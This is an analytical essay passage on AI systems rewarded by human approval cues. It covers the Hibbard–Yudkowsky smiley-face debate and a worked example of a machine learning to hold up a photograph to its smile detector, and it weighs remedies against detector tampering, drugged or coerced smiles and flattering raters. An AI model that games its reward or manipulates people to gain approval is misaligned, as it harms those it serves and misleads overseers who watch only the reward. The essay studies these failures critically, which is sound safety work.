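*Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) describes a pilot study of whether people give undeserved praise to a cute robot. Such praise could leave the robot repeating mediocre behaviour without ever reaching its goal. But the robot wouldn't be deceiving anyone. People would feel warmly towards it because of what it is, and that counts as real approval, so a machine could want and get approval while doing its job badly.

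### Hibbard's proposal and the tiny smiley faces

Jaques and colleagues suggest that a machine motivated by the satisfaction people express will be less likely to act against their interests. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had made a similar but much more ambitious proposal in 2001. He wanted the most basic emotion of intelligent machines to be love for all humans. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hardwire this recogniser into a far more intelligent machine. The recogniser would reward the machine when people were happy and punish it when they were unhappy. It would be an anchor in the strict sense because its designers would fix it in advance.

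Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence, objected in 2003 that a drug could satisfy this design, and so could vast numbers of microscopic mannequins with happy faces. The machine would seem to work until it had the power to replace people. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, quotes this objection and replies that it describes a crude reflex, not an intelligent mind. An intelligent machine, he argues, would learn from its model of the world that lasting happiness comes from things like family, freedom and useful work. He compares the machine to a baby who first loves her mother for warmth, milk and smiles, and whose love becomes richer as she learns more about her. He adds that the happiness in his wife's voice matters greatly to him, but he would never consider replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

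This is a good description of how simple cues can lead to a rich attachment, and it resembles the models of Byrnes and Cannell. But a machine with a better model of the world wouldn't necessarily value the right things in it. It would learn that friendship makes people happy, and also that a drug makes them look happy faster. Hibbard rejects the doll because he already cares about his wife. He doesn't explain why a machine that began by valuing the sound of happiness would come to care about the person making the sound.

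The argument resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter asking whether a network trained to recognise smiling people would also accept a tiny picture of a smiley face. If so, a sufficiently powerful machine might fill the galaxy with such pictures. Hibbard replied in *Re: Two draft papers* (2006) that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than a human, and tiny pictures wouldn't fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he added that the scenario contradicts itself, because it needs a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a picture from a person.

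Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, agrees that a superintelligence could easily distinguish a smiley from a human smile, but argues that this doesn't mean it would classify them as someone wants. Nothing in an image marks it as a good example. Suppose that engineers train a recogniser on smiles labelled "good", and on frowns, cats and boats labelled "bad". One rule that fits all the labels accepts only smiles on living human faces, and another accepts anything with an upturned mouth. The rules differ only on things that weren't in the training set, such as molecular smileys, so training results can't show which rule the recogniser has learned. A larger network given the same examples could also learn the second rule.

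Yudkowsky's later essay *Magical Categories* illustrates this with the story of an army network trained to detect tanks in photographs. All the tank pictures were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network learned to recognise clouds instead. He says the story may not be true, but the problem is real. In the museum study, a network trained on faces at the moment of a keypress might likewise do much worse on faces at other times.

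Hibbard is probably right that engineers could train a recogniser to reject smileys, now that the problem has been raised. His charge of contradiction is weaker, because the recogniser in his 2001 design is a fixed component, separate from the intelligence that plans what to do. The machine could distinguish a smiley from a person and still receive a reward for making one, since the design provides no way for that distinction to affect the reward.

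By 2004 Hibbard had changed the design so that the machine would keep learning who was human and happy, and the people it currently recognised would confirm or correct its judgements. He thought a fixed recogniser would become outdated as the world changed. Yudkowsky saw no important difference, because the machine would now need signs of agreement as well as happiness, and it could produce the agreement by making tiny speakers that said yes.

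Richard Loosemore took Hibbard's side. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) proposes "checking code" that compares the machine's goals with what its programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had considered something similar in 2011 and objected that the machine might rewire the programmers' brains to make them agree. Loosemore asks why a machine instructed to check before it acts would do this without checking first. He also argues that an intelligent machine would know its own reasoning can go wrong, so it would be incoherent for it to carry on as though it could not be mistaken when its makers protested that a plan was a terrible mistake.

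The point about checking first is a good one, because a rule against acting without permission, unlike a goal of getting as much agreement as possible, gives the machine no reason to manufacture agreement. The argument from fallibility is less convincing, because it applies to beliefs. A machine rewarded for smiles could reason without error, accept that its makers had intended something else, and still have no motive to act on that belief.

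Loosemore also suggests that a safer mind would balance many weak constraints instead of maximising one quantity, and offers the world's seven billion people as examples. They show that minds can start with crude cues and end up caring about each other. But none of them has had the power to rewire everybody else, so they are weak evidence about how a machine with that power would behave.

Hibbard eventually found a different fault in his idea. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) writes that the machine would change people to make them easier to satisfy. He still rejects the smiley-face argument but calls it moot. Yudkowsky had raised a similar objection in 2003 when he wrote about the drug, so the two men ended up closer on the more important point than their argument about smileys suggests.

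### Getting the smile without the approval

The dispute was confusing partly because it combined three failures. A machine may misclassify a picture as a happy person. It may use coercion or drugs to get a real smile from a real person. Or it may tamper with its own detector, for example by feeding it a recording or changing the number it produces.

| | Is anyone there? | Is that person pleased? | Would a better smile detector help? |
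|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified picture | No | No | Yes |
| Smile obtained by threats | Yes | No | Only if it recognised forced smiles |
| Smile obtained by drugs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tampering with the detector | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | No |

Hibbard's reply about better recognition therefore deals only with pictures and perhaps forced smiles. Yudkowsky made the same point in *Magical Categories*. Even if a detector accepted exactly the expressions Hibbard would call smiles, a powerful enough machine could fix people's faces in a permanent smile.

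The drugged smile is the most difficult case. The person is present, may be looking at the machine, and is pleased, and the machine's action caused the pleasure. All four conditions from the cot example hold, as they did for the boy in the mud. But the person doesn't feel good about the machine's action, because the drug caused the pleasure directly, without the person judging the machine. No detector of faces, voices or even pleasure in the brain could find this difference from the pleasure alone.

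Tampering differs from the other failures because it doesn't need a cue. A machine that can set its own reward to the maximum can do so without seeing a person or even a picture of one.

### When a photograph pays better than a person

A hypothetical example shows how reinforcement learning turns a smile detector's error into a habit. A machine can either help a person or hold a photograph of a smiling face in front of its camera. Its reward is 1 when its smile detector fires and 0 when it doesn't.

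Helping pleases the person 80% of the time. The detector fires on 90% of the occasions when the person is pleased and on 5% of the others. The photograph is sharp and well lit, so it sets off the detector 95% of the time. The average rewards are:

helping = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73

photograph = 0.95

The machine starts out having learned that helping is worth 0.73. It has never tried the photograph, which it values at 0. It usually chooses the action it values more, but on one turn in 20 it tries the other in case that one is better. Each time it tries the photograph, its estimate moves halfway towards the reward. For simplicity, it receives the average reward every time.

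| Times it has tried the photograph | Value of the photograph | Value of helping | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.73 | Helping |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.73 | Helping |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.73 | Helping |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.73 | Photograph |

After about 60 turns, the machine switches to the photograph and helps on only one turn in 20. Its average reward rises from 0.74 to 0.94 per turn, while the share of turns on which it pleases somebody falls from 76% to 4%. An engineer who looked only at the reward would think the machine had improved.

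This is specification gaming, and it doesn't require the machine to be confused about photographs or to want to deceive anyone. The agents in Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's simulation did much the same when they found loops that a faulty internal model scored highly. Stopping a machine from experimenting would keep it from discovering the photograph this way. But this would protect only against less capable machines, because one that could predict how its own detector works wouldn't need to experiment.

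A better detector would help, but less than its accuracy on ordinary pictures suggests. If this photograph set off the detector only 60% of the time, the machine would do better by helping. But it could then look for a photograph that set off the detector more often. If just one picture in 10,000 worked better than helping, a machine that tried 10,000 pictures at random would have a 63% chance of finding at least one, and a machine that searched intelligently would need to try far fewer.

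### More cues and checks on contingency

Designers could require a voice detector to fire along with the face detector. If the two detectors have the same error rates and their errors are independent, helping is still worth about 0.65, while a silent photograph is worth only about 0.05. But playing a video of a delighted person is worth 0.90 if the face and voice in it each pass 95% of the time, so the machine would do better to play the video than to help.

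An extra cue is therefore useful as long as the machine can't produce it. Touch would be harder to fake than a picture, and a machine with no arms couldn't press its own touch sensor. But this machine learns to set off all the detectors at once, so their errors don't stay independent. Extra cues also make accidental errors more likely if the detectors are poor, as the voice components in the 2022 reward function were.

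A contingency check would test whether the smiles depend on what the machine does. A simple measure is the rate of smiles after the machine acts minus the rate at other times. If a person smiles 73% of the time after being helped and 20% of the time otherwise, helping scores 0.73 − 0.20 = 0.53. A photograph left in front of the camera scores 0.95 − 0.95 = 0. But if the machine lifts the photograph only after it acts, and otherwise watches the person, the photograph scores 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75, which is again higher than the score for helping.

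Approval cues that a machine fakes for itself can follow its actions more reliably than any person's reactions would. Designers might therefore treat a response that is too regular as the machine's own work, much as Bahrick and Watson suggest that babies may recognise themselves by perfect contingency. This would catch a careless fake, but the machine could learn to withhold the fake now and then. Real reactions are also hard to match to their causes. Cui and colleagues point out that people react after varying delays and sometimes before an event they see coming, so a strict check on timing would reject some genuine approval.

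Neither remedy deals with drugs or threats. A drugged person may smile, laugh and speak warmly, all in direct response to what the machine did.

### Letting the learned judgement take over

A more promising idea is to use the detector only for training. While the machine is weak, nearly all the smiles it detects come from people it has pleased. A predictor could learn from these occasions what it is for a person to be pleased with the machine, and the machine could then pursue that instead of the smile. It would have no reason to hold up a photograph or tamper with the detector, because it would predict that neither would please anyone. Hibbard's comparison with babies and Cannell's proxy matching both depend on something like this.

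However, the detector keeps training the machine. If the machine ever tries the photograph, by accident or while exploring, it gets a reward, and its update rule raises the value it assigns to photographs. After enough tries, it prefers photographs to helping. Designers could prevent this by stopping the updates early. In the example, if they stop them after the machine has tried the photograph twice, it goes on helping because it values helping at 0.73 and the photograph at 0.71. If they wait until it has tried a third time, its preference for photographs becomes permanent.

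In a 2025 essay, Byrnes describes the choice as one between over-sculpting and under-sculpting a machine's desires. He compares learning from reward to sculpting, because it gradually shapes what the machine wants until it matches what the reward function rewards. A machine is over-sculpted if this goes on so long that its desires also fit the errors in the reward function, as with the machine and the photograph. If the process stops too soon, the machine is under-sculpted and keeps whatever desires it happened to have at that point.

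The problem with under-sculpting is easy to miss because a machine with frozen desires may behave well for a long time. Suppose three engineers in one office gave it all its early approval. It may have learned to want their praise in particular, or a tone of voice they share. Further experience would normally correct this, but it can't once the updates stop.

New situations also cause trouble. The 2022 paper on rewards for social robots mentions people who look uncomfortable while they exercise, although they enjoy it or think it does them good. A machine whose desires became fixed before it met such people might treat every grimace as disapproval and interrupt them. More knowledge wouldn't necessarily help, because the machine could learn that a runner is glad to be running and still have no settled preference between how she looks now and how she will feel about the run later.

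Byrnes thinks that stopping all updates at a fixed time is too crude, and that blocking only particular kinds of update would be better. For instance, designers could ignore any reward that arrives when no person is in the room. That would stop the photograph from changing what the machine wants, while the engineers and the runner could still correct it. But deciding which rewards to ignore requires a better way to recognise fake approval than the detector. A rule about who is in the room would also allow rewards triggered by a drugged or frightened person.

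The machine might help with this itself. Many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug because they know it would change what they want. A machine that already wanted people to be pleased with it could avoid the photograph for the same reason. But it would have to learn that desire before it discovered the photograph, and understand its own learning well enough to see the danger. Nobody can yet guarantee that this will happen.

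### Machines raised among other machines

All these remedies depend on the machine getting its early rewards mostly from humans. Crude detectors work well for babies and young animals because the right creatures are usually nearby. This condition would not hold for a machine that spent its early life mainly with other artificial agents.

If those agents had realistic faces and voices, they would set off its detectors as often as people did, and it would learn to want the approval of whoever was showing the faces. If they had no faces, its detectors would rarely fire, so it would learn very little. The few firings might be mostly accidental, since genuine occasions would be rare.

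Choosing between these cues involves a trade-off. A human face is specific to humans, but a machine can easily fake one. Contingency rules out a photograph that stays in place, but it isn't specific to humans, since other machines can respond more promptly and consistently than people do. A machine that relied on contingency might therefore prefer the company of other machines.

Designers can choose a machine's surroundings in a way that parents mostly can't choose a child's. They could let the machine learn from social reward only while it deals with people, not other agents. It might still learn slowly, because people react less often than simulated agents do and soon tire of giving feedback. In the museum study, visitors pressed the keys often at first and then much less.

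### Machines that meet people only in text

A machine that interacts with people only through text cannot see their faces, and text provides no good substitute. Jaques and colleagues mention tone in text as a possible cue, and a program can learn to recognise gratitude or annoyance in writing. But "thank you" is a learned convention, whereas the form of a human laugh is inherited. Designers could hardwire a detector for grateful words, as Hibbard wanted to do for happy faces, but it would have the same faults and be even easier to fool, because such a machine is best at producing text.

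Explicit ratings, such as button presses, are unambiguous in a way that smiles and tones of voice aren't. In a method that Christiano and colleagues published in 2017, a model learns to predict people's button presses, and its predictions serve as the reward for another system. Button presses played a similar role in the experiment with the gripper. But people may press the button because an answer flatters them or sounds confident. Their approval is then real, but they might withdraw it if they knew more, and a machine rewarded for immediate ratings would still learn to get it.

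It may be better to replace each function of the cues separately than to look for a textual equivalent of the smile. To establish that a person is present, designers could accept feedback only through a verified person's account that the machine can't write to. This would protect against praise the machine wrote itself much better than any judgement of writing style. To learn whether the person is really pleased, designers could ask her again after a few weeks, once she knows whether the advice worked. The delay would make flattery less rewarding, but it would also slow learning and make it less clear which answer she was judging.

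A verified account would show that a person sent the praise, but not whether she sent it freely. A machine could threaten her, or gradually persuade her to be satisfied with less, and her ratings would stay as favourable as before. To detect this, someone the machine had not influenced would have to examine how it won her approval.
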